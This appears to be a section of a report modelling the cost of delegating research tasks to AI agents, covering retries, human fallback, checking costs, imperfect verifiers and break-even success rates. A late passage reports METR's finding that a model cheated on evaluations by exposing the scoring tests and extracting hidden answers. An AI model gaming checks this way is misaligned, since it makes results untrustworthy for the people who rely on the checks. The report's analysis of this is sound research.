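Suppose that a check reveals, at no cost and without error, whether an attempt has succeeded. (Real checks are neither free nor perfect, and the next section prices them.) Suppose also that every attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before. The user pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* is then back at the start. The expected number of attempts, *N*, must therefore satisfy

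N = 1 + (1 − p) · N

which gives N = 1/p. As each attempt costs *c*, the expected spending is *c/p*.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) named this quantity and computed it for ten language models on six sets of questions. The results show that the price of an attempt is a poor guide on its own. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000048 per correct answer and OpenAI's o1 cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the small model cost $15.33 per correct answer and o1 cost $2.85. These costs allow a human expert to take over any problem where that is cheaper. The small model was still far cheaper to run on the contest problems, but it rarely solved them. The paper also tested common ways of raising accuracy with extra computation, such as asking a model several times and taking the majority answer,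 and found that the gain in accuracy was rarely worth the cost.

The agent is cheaper than the researcher when *c/p* is less than *wt*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *c/(wt)*. In the example, this threshold is 13.3% at every task length, because the costs of the run and the researcher rise by the same proportion as tasks get longer. The success curve determines how long a task can be before the agent's success rate falls to 13.3%.

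An informal model from February 2026 applies this calculation to an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours. The assumptions are that the agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work and that each step costs $0.22, or $17.60 per hour of task length. The table shows the cost per success, before the cost of checking, for two of the curves in the previous section.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Researcher at $150 an hour |
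|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $427 | $369 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | $2,588 | $1,346 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | $11,767 | $3,375 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | About $180,000 | $13,744 | $6,000 |

With a constant hazard, the agent is cheaper than the researcher for tasks up to about 16 hours, roughly three times its horizon. Under the Weibull, it is still slightly cheaper at 24 hours but loses its advantage soon after. The model's author concluded that raising this limit much would take a longer horizon rather than cheaper computing, because the price of a step only multiplies the cost, whereas the horizon enters the exponent.

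This conclusion holds for a constant hazard but not for METR's curve. The next table gives the break-even length in this report's invented example with the original values, with the price of an attempt halved, and with the horizon doubled.

| Success curve | $20 an hour, 8-hour horizon | $10 an hour, 8-hour horizon | $20 an hour, 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 hours | 31 hours | 47 hours |
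| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 47 hours | 78 hours | 95 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 70 hours | 169 hours | 139 hours |

Doubling the horizon always doubles the break-even length. Halving the price adds only 8 hours to it when the hazard is constant, because each additional 8 hours of task length halves the success rate. Under the log-logistic curve, the success rate falls so slowly on long tasks that halving the price helps more than doubling the horizon. The shape of the success curve beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks, largely determines whether cheap computing can make up for unreliable agents.

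### When some tasks are much harder than others

All these costs assume that a failed attempt doesn't change the probability that the next one succeeds. Erol and colleagues could defend this assumption because they estimated *p* separately for each problem, by running the same model on it many times. A time horizon gives only an average success rate across tasks. Retrying works well if the agent has a 50% chance on every task, but it is useless if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never the other half.

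When tasks differ in their chance of success, *p*, an estimate of the cost of retrying based on the average *p* is always too low. Suppose one task has a 25% chance of success and another has 75%. The average is 50%, which would mean two attempts per success. But the first task needs four attempts on average, two more than that estimate, and the second needs 1.33, only 0.67 fewer, so the mean is 2.67. In general, the mean of 1/*p* is higher than 1 divided by the mean of *p* whenever *p* varies.

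How much higher depends on how many tasks have a very low chance of success. Suppose that success rates follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetric hump centered on 50% with density 6p(1 − p). The mean number of attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1/p) · 6p(1 − p) dp = ∫₀¹ 6(1 − p) dp = 3

instead of 2, and the cost of a completed 8-hour task rises from $320 to $480. If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but the integral becomes ∫₀¹ (1/p) dp, which is infinite.

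Every task drawn from this distribution has some chance of success, but the mean number of attempts is infinite because a few tasks are almost hopeless. Tasks with success rates between 1% and 10% add about 2.3 attempts to the mean. Those between 0.1% and 1% are a tenth as common but need ten times as many attempts, so they add another 2.3, as does every further factor of ten. Because the mean is infinite, there is no sensible budget for retrying until success. In practice no one would keep paying for thousands of runs, so the total cost depends mainly on when the user gives up.

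METR's data suggest that success rates vary even more across real tasks than a uniform distribution implies. If success rates were uniformly distributed, six runs would all have the same result on only 29% of tasks, and more runs would lower that share. For GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, the share was about two thirds, split evenly between all successes and all failures. Six or eight failures don't prove that the agent can't do a task, since it would often fail that many times in a row on a task with a 10% success rate. Still, anyone who computes *c/p* from a success curve and then retries every failure should expect to spend much more than *c/p*.

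The simple average is correct only when the buyer has many tasks and doesn't mind which get done. If the agent tries each task once and moves on, total spending divided by the number of successes is *c* divided by the average *p*, however much the tasks differ. Open mathematical problems come close to this case, because a solution to any of them is worth having. In a trial that Epoch AI reported in September 2026, AI solved 2 of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a spending cap of $300 on each problem. The average cost per solution was therefore at most $10,200 (68 × $300 / 2). The whole effort reportedly solved five problems for more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each.

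We would expect the higher cost in the second case if the system can solve some problems but not others, because additional money goes increasingly to problems it has already failed to solve. With so few solutions, though, chance could explain much of the difference. A mathematician couldn't use either figure to determine the cost of solving one particular problem from the list. For most of them, no amount of retrying with the same system may work.

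### Handing failures to a person

For most research tasks, unlike the Erdős problems, a person could do the work at a roughly known cost, which limits what a user can lose by trying an agent first. If a person takes over after *n* failed attempts, total spending on the task is at most *nc* + *wt*. In the example, a user who allows two attempts pays at most $1,520 for the 8-hour task, $320 more than if the researcher had done it from the start.

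Let *q* be the chance that another attempt succeeds, given the failures so far. The attempt costs *c* and saves the human cost *wt* with probability *q*, so it is worthwhile if *q* is greater than *c/(wt)*. This is the same 13.3% threshold as before, but *q* falls with every failure unless all tasks are equally hard. The user should stop when *q* drops below the threshold.

The table gives *q* for four mixes of tasks that all have an average success rate of 50%. In the last mix, the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, which roughly matches GPT-5's pattern.

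| Mix of tasks | First attempt | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Beta(2,2) | 50% | 40% | 33% | 29% |
| Uniform | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Thirds | 50% | 17% | 10% | 6% |

Under the Beta(2,2) distribution the user should make 11 attempts before calling in the researcher. With the mix of thirds, the second attempt is barely worth its price, and the third is not. The costs of a completed 8-hour task differ accordingly:

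| Mix of tasks | Retrying until success | Best number of attempts before fallback | Cost with fallback | Effective labor rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coin flips | $320 | No limit | $320 | $40 an hour |
| Beta(2,2) | $480 | 11 | $446 | $56 an hour |
| Uniform | Infinite | 6 | $563 | $70 an hour |
| Thirds | Infinite | 2 | $740 | $93 an hour |

An agent with the same 50% horizon can therefore cost anywhere from $40 to $93 an hour before any checking, depending only on how its failures are spread across tasks. The last row is probably the most realistic. There the agent still costs well below the researcher's $150 an hour, but it saves only about half as much as *c/p* implies. Most of the $740 is human labor, because the researcher does 42% of the tasks, which adds an average of $500 per task across all tasks. Cheaper runs would lower the remaining $240 but have little effect on the labor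 cost.

Erol and colleagues instead compare each model's cost-of-pass with the price of an expert on each problem, and assign the problem to whichever is cheaper. Their expert keeps the cost finite when no model can solve a problem, as fallback does here. But the comparison requires knowing in advance how likely each model is to solve each problem. With the mix of thirds, a user who knew this would send the impossible tasks straight to the researcher and retry only the coin flips. The average cost would then be (160 + 320 + 1,200)/3, or $560. Knowing which tasks suit the agent is therefore worth up to $180 per 8-hour task, more than the price of an attempt.

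Experienced users have some of this knowledge, and they may learn more from a brief look at the task or at the agent's first failure. A run that stopped because a file was missing is worth repeating once the file is there, but if the agent misunderstood the research question, another run will probably fail the same way unless the user rewrites the instructions or switches models. Changing something between attempts makes them more independent, so the *q* values for identical retries are pessimistic for a skilled user.

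Human fallback also requires assuming that the person will succeed. Erol and colleagues assume near-perfect experts, which is reasonable for exam questions with known answers. In research, the researcher would probably also fail at some of the tasks that an agent fails at. The cost *wt* would then be too low for the tasks handed to the researcher.

### Splitting a long task into parts

A user can also reduce the cost of failure by giving the agent less to do at a time. An attempt at a 32-hour task costs $640 and, under the log-logistic curve, succeeds 23% of the time, so independent retries would cost about $2,760 per success. Suppose the task splits into four 8-hour parts, each no harder than a typical 8-hour task. If the user checks every part and repeats only those that fail, each part costs $320 on average and the whole task costs $1,280. This is cheaper because a failure in one part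 doesn't require redoing the other three.

The benefit of splitting the task depends on those checks between the parts. If the user checks only the final result, all four parts have to succeed in the same pass, which happens 6% of the time. The cost then rises to $10,240, much more than letting one agent attempt the whole task.

The informal model of February 2026 covers both cases and reaches opposite conclusions about them. In the model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon can complete an 80-hour task for $11,741, and dividing the task into eight parts, with human review and retries, cuts this to about $5,100 plus the cost of coordination. But dividing a 160-hour plan among ten agents gives a success rate of only 2.6%, compared with 16% for a single agent that attempts the whole plan. This second calculation allows each of the ten agents one try, and the plan fails if any of them fails. The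 author attributes the low success rate to a falling hazard, since every fresh agent starts again at the riskiest stage. Zhao's analysis casts doubt on that explanation, and in any case a manager who could check the parts would repeat the ones that failed.

Splitting the task also makes it cheaper to have a researcher take over when the agent fails. If the agent can't do one step of the 32-hour task, a user who assigns the whole task at once will eventually pay a researcher $4,800 to do all of it, while a user who has split it into four pays $1,200 for the part with that step and keeps the agent's work on the others. With the mix of thirds and up to two attempts at each part, the four parts cost 4 × $740 = $2,960. A single attempt at the whole task, followed by the researcher if it fails, costs about $4,330 on average.

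Splitting the task saves money only if the work of splitting it costs less than the $1,370 difference. Someone must define the parts, tell each agent what it needs to know about the others, and join the results. Four parts have three boundaries between them, so the difference covers about $457 per boundary, or three hours of the researcher's time. This is plenty for a task such as cleaning four datasets in the same way, but it may not be enough when each part depends on judgments made in the previous one.

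Shorter parts raise the success rate further, but by less each time. Splitting the 32-hour task into sixteen 2-hour parts instead of four 8-hour parts raises the success rate per part from 50% to 77% and lowers the cost with independent retries from $1,280 to about $830. It also increases the number of boundaries from three to fifteen, so the extra splitting saves money only if each additional boundary costs less than $38, or a quarter of an hour of the researcher's time.

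Some research doesn't divide this way. A user can check a data-loading script before the analysis begins, but often can't tell whether a hypothesis was worth testing until the experiment is done. If the first part is choosing the hypothesis, the user may have no way to check it before the next part begins, and the agent can complete every later part correctly without producing a useful result.

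## The cost of checking, and of failures that pass the check

The calculation so far assumes that a user finds out for free, and without error, whether an attempt succeeded. In the invented example, checking an attempt at an 8-hour task costs $240, more than the $160 for the run itself. Every attempt needs a check, so each costs *c* + *v*, and with independent retries the cost per completed task rises from *c/p* to

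(c + v) / p

For the 8-hour task, the expected cost is $400/0.5 = $800 instead of $320, an effective labor rate of $100 an hour. For a 32-hour task, where the agent succeeds 23% of the time, it is about $6,900, more than the $4,800 a researcher would cost.

### The success rate has to exceed the checking share

Delegating is cheaper than using a researcher when (*c* + *v*)/*p* is less than *wt*, that is, when *p* exceeds (*c* + *v*)/(*wt*). In the example this threshold is 33.3%, up from 13.3% without checking. The same threshold applies to a user who makes one attempt and hands a failure to a person, since that policy costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*wt*.

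Now suppose that running the agent costs nothing. Let *r* be the checking cost as a share of the human cost, so that v = r · wt. With *c* at zero, the condition becomes

p > r

If checking takes a fifth of the time that doing the work would take, an agent that succeeds less than a fifth of the time costs more than a person, however cheap computing becomes. The share *r* also limits what a better agent can save. Even if the agent always succeeded, the user would still pay *r* times the human cost to check its work, so the cost can fall by at most a factor of 1/*r*. In the example, *r* is 20% and that factor is five.

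The table shows the longest tasks on which the agent in the example is cheaper than the researcher.

| Success curve | No checking | With checking | With checking, free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 23 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 47 hours | 17 hours | 33 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 70 hours | 18 hours | 40 hours |

With checking, the break-even length falls to between 13 and 18 hours under all three curves, so the choice of curve matters much less than it did without checking. METR also has a few tasks of that length.

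Checking also makes retries less worthwhile. In the previous section's mix of thirds, where a third of the tasks are impossible for the agent, a second attempt succeeds only 17% of the time. That was barely enough to justify a $160 run, and it isn't enough to justify $400 for a run and a check. The best policy is now to let the agent try once and give the task to the researcher if it fails, which costs 400 + 0.5 × 1,200 = $1,000 per 8-hour task, or $125 an hour. This is only a sixth less than the researcher's price.

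The informal model of February 2026 reaches the same limit with other numbers. Its online calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, sets review time to 0% by default, but the model's author also calculated costs with review at 20% of task length. At that setting, an agent with a 5-hour horizon and a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.7 completes an 8-hour task for $998, including $629 for review, compared with $1,200 for a researcher. A 40-hour task costs $37,172, about six times the researcher's $6,000. The agent needs a 20-hour horizon to bring that cost below the researcher's, to $5,871.

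The author also calculated that, if computing is free, the horizon for a 40-hour task must be at least 12 hours with 20% review, or 18.2 hours with 30% review. At these horizons, the curve gives a 20% and a 30% chance of success at 40 hours, matching the thresholds set by the rule p > r.

In this model, as in the invented example, human review makes up about 60% of the cost of an attempt. Review doesn't get cheaper when AI models do, so it limits the savings from cheaper models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will keep falling faster than the cost of verifying it, pushing firms to use unverified output. Skipping review would remove the limit on savings, but whether it would save money overall depends on how much damage undetected errors cause.

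### Review times in GDPval

The 20% is an assumption, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a measured value. This OpenAI benchmark covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, and compares model output with the work of professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. For the 220 tasks analyzed for time and cost, the professionals estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes. Assessing a deliverable took 109 minutes, so *r* was 27%.

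OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as the professional. In blind comparisons, however, expert graders rated its work better than the professional's only 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues treated this win rate as the chance that a user would accept the draft, which makes it the counterpart of *p*. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the review time and *H* the professional's time. A user who tries the model once, and redoes the task from scratch if the draft loses, spends on average

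M + R + (1 − p)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The work goes 404/360 = 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the user makes up to *n* attempts before doing the task by hand, the *k*-th attempt happens only when the previous k − 1 have failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding these up gives

(M + R) · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p + (1 − p)ⁿ · H

With no limit on attempts, this becomes (M + R)/p, the formula from the start of this section in minutes instead of dollars. For GPT-5 it is 113.5/0.39 = 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

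Both policies save time only if M + R is less than pH. For GPT-5, the win rate therefore has to exceed 113.5/404, or about 28%. The other models draft slightly faster, but this hardly changes the threshold because review accounts for nearly all of M + R.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review or redoing | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
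| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table and the only one that slows the professional down. Its win rate is below the threshold, so each retry adds to the loss, and a user who kept retrying until a draft was acceptable would take more than twice as long as without the model. With o4-mini, which is just above the threshold, the user roughly breaks even. The imbalance between running a model and checking its work is even greater in dollars, since a GPT-5 draft cost about 76 cents and its review cost $86.

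These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would win more often. A higher win rate could raise the speedup to at most 3.56, because the user would still spend 113.5 minutes per task even if every draft were good enough.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, puts the speedup from a single GPT-5 attempt between 1.12 and 3.56. It is 1.12 if the user redoes every losing draft from scratch and 3.56 if fixing one takes no time. The range is wide because Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often drafts lost but not how long they took to repair. The speedup would be 1.7 if a repair took half as long as doing the task, and 2.3 if it took a quarter as long.

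Other evidence in the same study suggests that 1.12 is too low. When Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the user could accept all the other drafts as they were, the professional would have to redo about 18% of tasks, and the speedup would be roughly 2.2.

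The estimate of 1.39 for unlimited attempts is harder to judge. It assumes that every draft of a given task has the same 39% chance of winning, which overstates the benefit of retrying when some tasks are much harder than others. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that users would improve their instructions after a failure and review later drafts more quickly, which would make retrying more worthwhile. Their review time of 109 minutes comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time and ranking at least two deliverables, so a user who had set the task might need less. In research, where a proper check can mean repeating an experiment, the share could well be higher than 27%.

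### When the check is wrong

In all these calculations the check is perfect. Suppose instead that it passes a share *f* of the failed attempts, and that each wrong result that passes does damage *D* before someone discovers the error and has the task redone. An attempt fails and passes with probability (1 − p)f. On average a correct result still takes 1/p attempts, so its cost is

(c + v + (1 − p)fD) / p

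If *f* is 0.1 and *D* is $2,000, the 8-hour task in the example costs (400 + 100)/0.5 = $1,000, instead of $800 with a perfect check.

The user also needs to know how many of the accepted results are wrong. Correct results pass with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability (1 − p)f, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With *f* at 0.1, the share of accepted results that are wrong is 9% for 8-hour tasks and 25% for 32-hour tasks. The check passes 10% of failures in both cases, but the agent fails more often on the longer tasks, so failures make up a larger share of what passes. A laboratory that gives its agents longer tasks without improving its checks will therefore accept more wrong results.

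*D* is hard to estimate, so Lijo proposes reporting the value at which delegation stops saving money. This break-even defect cost is the saving per task, before subtracting any damage from errors, divided by the number of extra wrong results per task. In the example, the agent saves $400 on an 8-hour task and 0.1 wrong results pass the check for every correct one, so the break-even value is $4,000. Delegation is financially worthwhile for a user who expects an undetected error to cost less than that.

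Lijo calculated the break-even defect cost for a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so the break-even defect cost is 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

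Retrying can't make up for a weak check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance of getting a correct result after any number of attempts at a task. That chance rises with each attempt but never exceeds the share of accepted results that are correct. In the example, this share is 91% at 8 hours and 75% at 32 hours.

The outcome is even worse when the agent cannot do some of the tasks. With the mix of thirds and *f* at 0.1, 9% of accepted results are wrong if the user makes one attempt per 8-hour task. If the user retries each task until a result passes, the share rises to 36%, because even the impossible tasks eventually produce an accepted result, which is always wrong. Stopping after two attempts keeps the share to 13%. The previous section justified a limit on attempts by the cost of runs, but a limit also reduces the share of accepted results that are wrong.

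Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write up to 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises, and accepted the first program that passed the exercise's own tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. Correct programs earned a reward and wrong ones a penalty. Even with computing treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero when the penalty was larger than the reward.

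#### How often real checks fail

On the same exercises, Iyengar estimated how often wrong programs pass the original tests. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and closely tracked ability across 17 models. This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, because a stronger model makes fewer errors, even if those errors are harder to catch. For instance, if the weak model succeeded 20% of the time and the strong model 90%, Iyengar's lowest and highest rates would mean that 6% of the weak model's accepted programs were wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Because *f* depends on both the agent and the check, a laboratory that measured it with last year's agent has to measure it again.

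AI checkers are cheaper than people, but some have a high *f*. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a model accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. In the example, an *f* of 0.5 would make a third of the accepted 8-hour results wrong.

Taking the majority of nine such verdicts slightly raised the share of wrong answers that passed, to 53%. Combining verdicts helps only if the checkers make different mistakes, and here a third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight models. On doctoral-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

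The same difficulty arises in research. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for economic theory in which one AI system proposes results and another tries to refute them. The paper warns that surviving these attempts is evidence that a result is correct, not proof. If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, or a simulation confirms a claim only for the one random seed tried, the error goes undetected.

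Checks also reject correct work. If a check passes only a share *a* of the correct attempts, the cost per accepted correct result becomes

(c + v + (1 − p)fD) / (ap)

Even if no wrong results pass, a check that rejects one correct attempt in ten raises the cost of the 8-hour task from $800 to $889. Rejecting correct work is more serious when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on an agent that repairs software, 32.5% of single attempts were correct. An AI checker rejected some of these, so 25.1% of all attempts were both correct and accepted.

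An audit described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) suggests that such errors can be common in test programs. It found 28 defects in the checks for one set of software tasks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. One of those two came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases, so a design could fail one of the 13 cases and still pass. In 27 of the 28 instances, the people running the tests had first blamed the model. These are counts of faulty checks, not rates, so we can't get *a* or *f* from them.

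### How much checking is worth paying for

A user can lower *f* by checking for longer, which raises *v*. Lijo's model of this trade-off borrows from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s for finding ships and submarines. Suppose a wrong result contains one error, and that a checker who looks steadily takes *κ* minutes on average to find it. After *V* minutes, the chance of having missed it is

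f = exp(−V/κ)

The probability that the result is wrong and the checker hasn't noticed is then (1 − p) · exp(−V/κ). One more minute of checking catches such an error with a chance of about 1/κ and avoids damage *D*, here measured in minutes of work. That minute is worth spending as long as

(1 − p) · exp(−V/κ) · D/κ > 1

The checker should therefore stop when the probability of an unnoticed error has fallen to κ/D. Solving for the checking time gives

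V = κ · ln((1 − p)D/κ)

or zero if the agent's error rate, 1 − p, is already below κ/D.

The chance of a remaining error at which a checker should stop doesn't depend on how good the agent is. In Lijo's illustration, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and missing it loses 590 minutes more than catching it, so the checker stops when the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. This takes 20 minutes of checking if the agent is wrong half the time, and 12 minutes if it is wrong a tenth of the time. A better agent therefore saves checking time, but the final results are no more reliable until the agent is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

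Showing that an agent has reached that level is expensive. A user has to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.85%.

In the invented example, the $240 check of an 8-hour task takes 96 minutes of a researcher's time, which implies a *κ* of 42 minutes when *f* is 0.1. If *D* is $2,000, or 800 minutes of that time, the formula gives a best check of 94 minutes, close to the 96 in the example. If *D* is $10,000, the best check takes 161 minutes and lets through only 2% of failures. The longer check reduces the cost of a completed task from $1,800 to about $1,340. This is still more than the researcher's $1,200, so the agent isn't worth using on 8-hour tasks when damage is that high.

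The formula for *V* depends on the exponential search law. When Lijo simulated other laws, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the remaining error rate varied with the agent's ability. The model also assumes that enough looking will find any error. In research, a reviewer who shares the agent's mistaken assumption may never find the resulting error, in which case *f* stays above some nonzero minimum however long the reviewer checks.

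#### Checking too little

Lijo's paper shows that, under any search law, someone who overestimates an agent's reliability will check less, finish sooner and let more errors through. If the law is exponential and the agent is bad enough that the user still checks something, underestimating its error rate by a factor *m* adds *κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per task, including later damage. If *κ* is 5 and *m* is 10, the user saves about 12 minutes of work but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor adds only 7 minutes, so a user who is unsure should assume that the agent is worse than it seems.

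People may also check too little when others bear the consequences of errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to verify the result, while the employer bears part of the loss from failures. Even a worker who misjudges nothing can then gain from delegating when the employer loses. In the model, the worker's benefit is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. For a cost estimate, *f* therefore depends on the checker's incentives as well as on skill.

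Lijo tested parts of the checking model on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs with nine figures from the quarterly filings of three companies, and Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours, and included how often the drafts were wrong. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27/600).

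When the stated error rate was true, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup found about a third of the inserted errors.

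In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the reviewer's instructions put the rate at 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when the instructions gave the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none at the true rate. Using the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes and caused 135 minutes of damage per brief.

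The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked at a line that showed the figure was wrong, so all the extra errors came from checking less. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

This is good evidence that one AI reviewer adjusts its effort to the error rate it is given, so a user setting up such a reviewer should give it a cautious estimate. It is weak evidence about *f* in general. Lijo tested only one reviewer model, with the costs written into its prompt, and nine lookups were enough to find any error. All the errors were artificial because the drafting model made none of its own in 140 briefs, and natural errors may be harder to spot. The results come from a single-author preprint and do not directly measure how human reviewers behave.

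### What cheating does to a horizon

An attempt can also pass because the agent exploited the check. When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its task suite in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

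METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The second is especially uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. But the gap between the first and the third shows how much false successes can change a cost estimate.

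Suppose that a buyer's automatic check can't detect cheating, and that METR's standard rule identifies the true successes. With the example's slope of 0.6, 95% of attempts at 8-hour tasks would appear to succeed (a horizon of 270 hours), but 57% would be correct (a horizon of 11.3 hours). At the example's prices, the buyer would expect to pay about $420 for a correct result but would pay about $700, not counting any damage from wrong results. About 40% of the accepted results would be wrong. On 32-hour tasks, 86% of attempts would appear to succeed and 29% would be correct, so two thirds of the accepted results would be wrong.

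The implied *f* is between 0.8 and 0.9, far above the 0.1 in the example. This case is extreme because the model cheats often and the check never detects it. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the rate could be different in a buyer's work. Still, the success rate a buyer observes is the share of attempts that pass the check, *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and a cheating agent can raise it by increasing *f* without getting better at the task. To estimate *p*, someone has to examine a sample of the passing runs for cheating, and the time this takes belongs in *v*.

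## Which success threshold to use

In the invented example, running and checking the agent on an 8-hour task costs $400, a third of the $1,200 the researcher would cost, so using the agent saves money only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. The required success rate is higher if a failure does damage beyond the cost of the run, the check and the redo. People who cite time horizons usually apply a fixed standard of 50% or 80%, and some argue for 99%. Each standard is right for a particular size of loss from failure, which a short formula gives.

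### The break-even success rate

Take the policy of one attempt with human fallback. The user always pays *c* + *v*. With probability 1 − *p* the attempt fails, and the user then bears the failure loss *L* and pays a person *wt* to do the task. This is cheaper than hiring the person from the start when

c + v + (1 − p)(wt + L) < wt

Solving for *p* gives the break-even success probability:

p* = (c + v + L) / (wt + L)

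A user who retries until success expects to spend (c + v + (1 − p)L)/p. This is less than *wt* when c + v + L < p(wt + L), which is the same condition. The two policies agree because every independent attempt costs *c* + *v*, saves *wt* with probability *p*, and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so if the first attempt is worth making, another is worth making after a failure. When tasks differ in difficulty, a failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success, and the user should compare p* with that lower chance.

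The formula is easier to interpret as a tolerable failure rate:

1 − p* = (wt − c − v) / (wt + L)

The numerator is what a successful attempt saves, and the denominator is how much more a failure costs than a success. For the 8-hour task, the ratio is 800/(1,200 + *L*), so the user can tolerate failure two thirds of the time if *L* is zero, but only one time in ten if *L* is $6,800.

Solving for *L* instead shows which failure loss makes a given threshold correct:

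L = (p* · wt − c − v) / (1 − p*)

The 50% horizon is the right cut-off when L = wt − 2(c + v), and the 80% horizon is right when L = 4wt − 5(c + v). Anyone who uses either horizon to limit what they delegate is therefore assuming something about failure costs, whether or not they state it.

The table applies the formula to the example, using METR's log-logistic curve.

| Failure loss *L* | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth delegating | *L* in dollars at that length |
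|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17.8 hours | $0 |
| wt/3 | 50% | 8 hours | $400 |
| wt | 67% | 3.6 hours | $539 |
| 7wt/3 | 80% | 1.6 hours | $565 |
| About 66wt | 99% | 2.4 minutes | $390 |

Between the 50% and 99% rows, the longest task shrinks by a factor of 200, but the dollar loss hardly changes. This matters when the damage doesn't depend on the length of the task. A wrong unit conversion takes a minute to write and can ruin the same experiment as a week of bad analysis. If every failure costs the same amount, and that amount is above about $565, the agent in the example isn't worth using at any task length. Shorter tasks don't help, because the agent fails less often but also saves less each time. The user would need a better check or a better agent. With a constant hazard rate, the limit would be about $1,150.

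### The arguments for 50%, 80% and 99%

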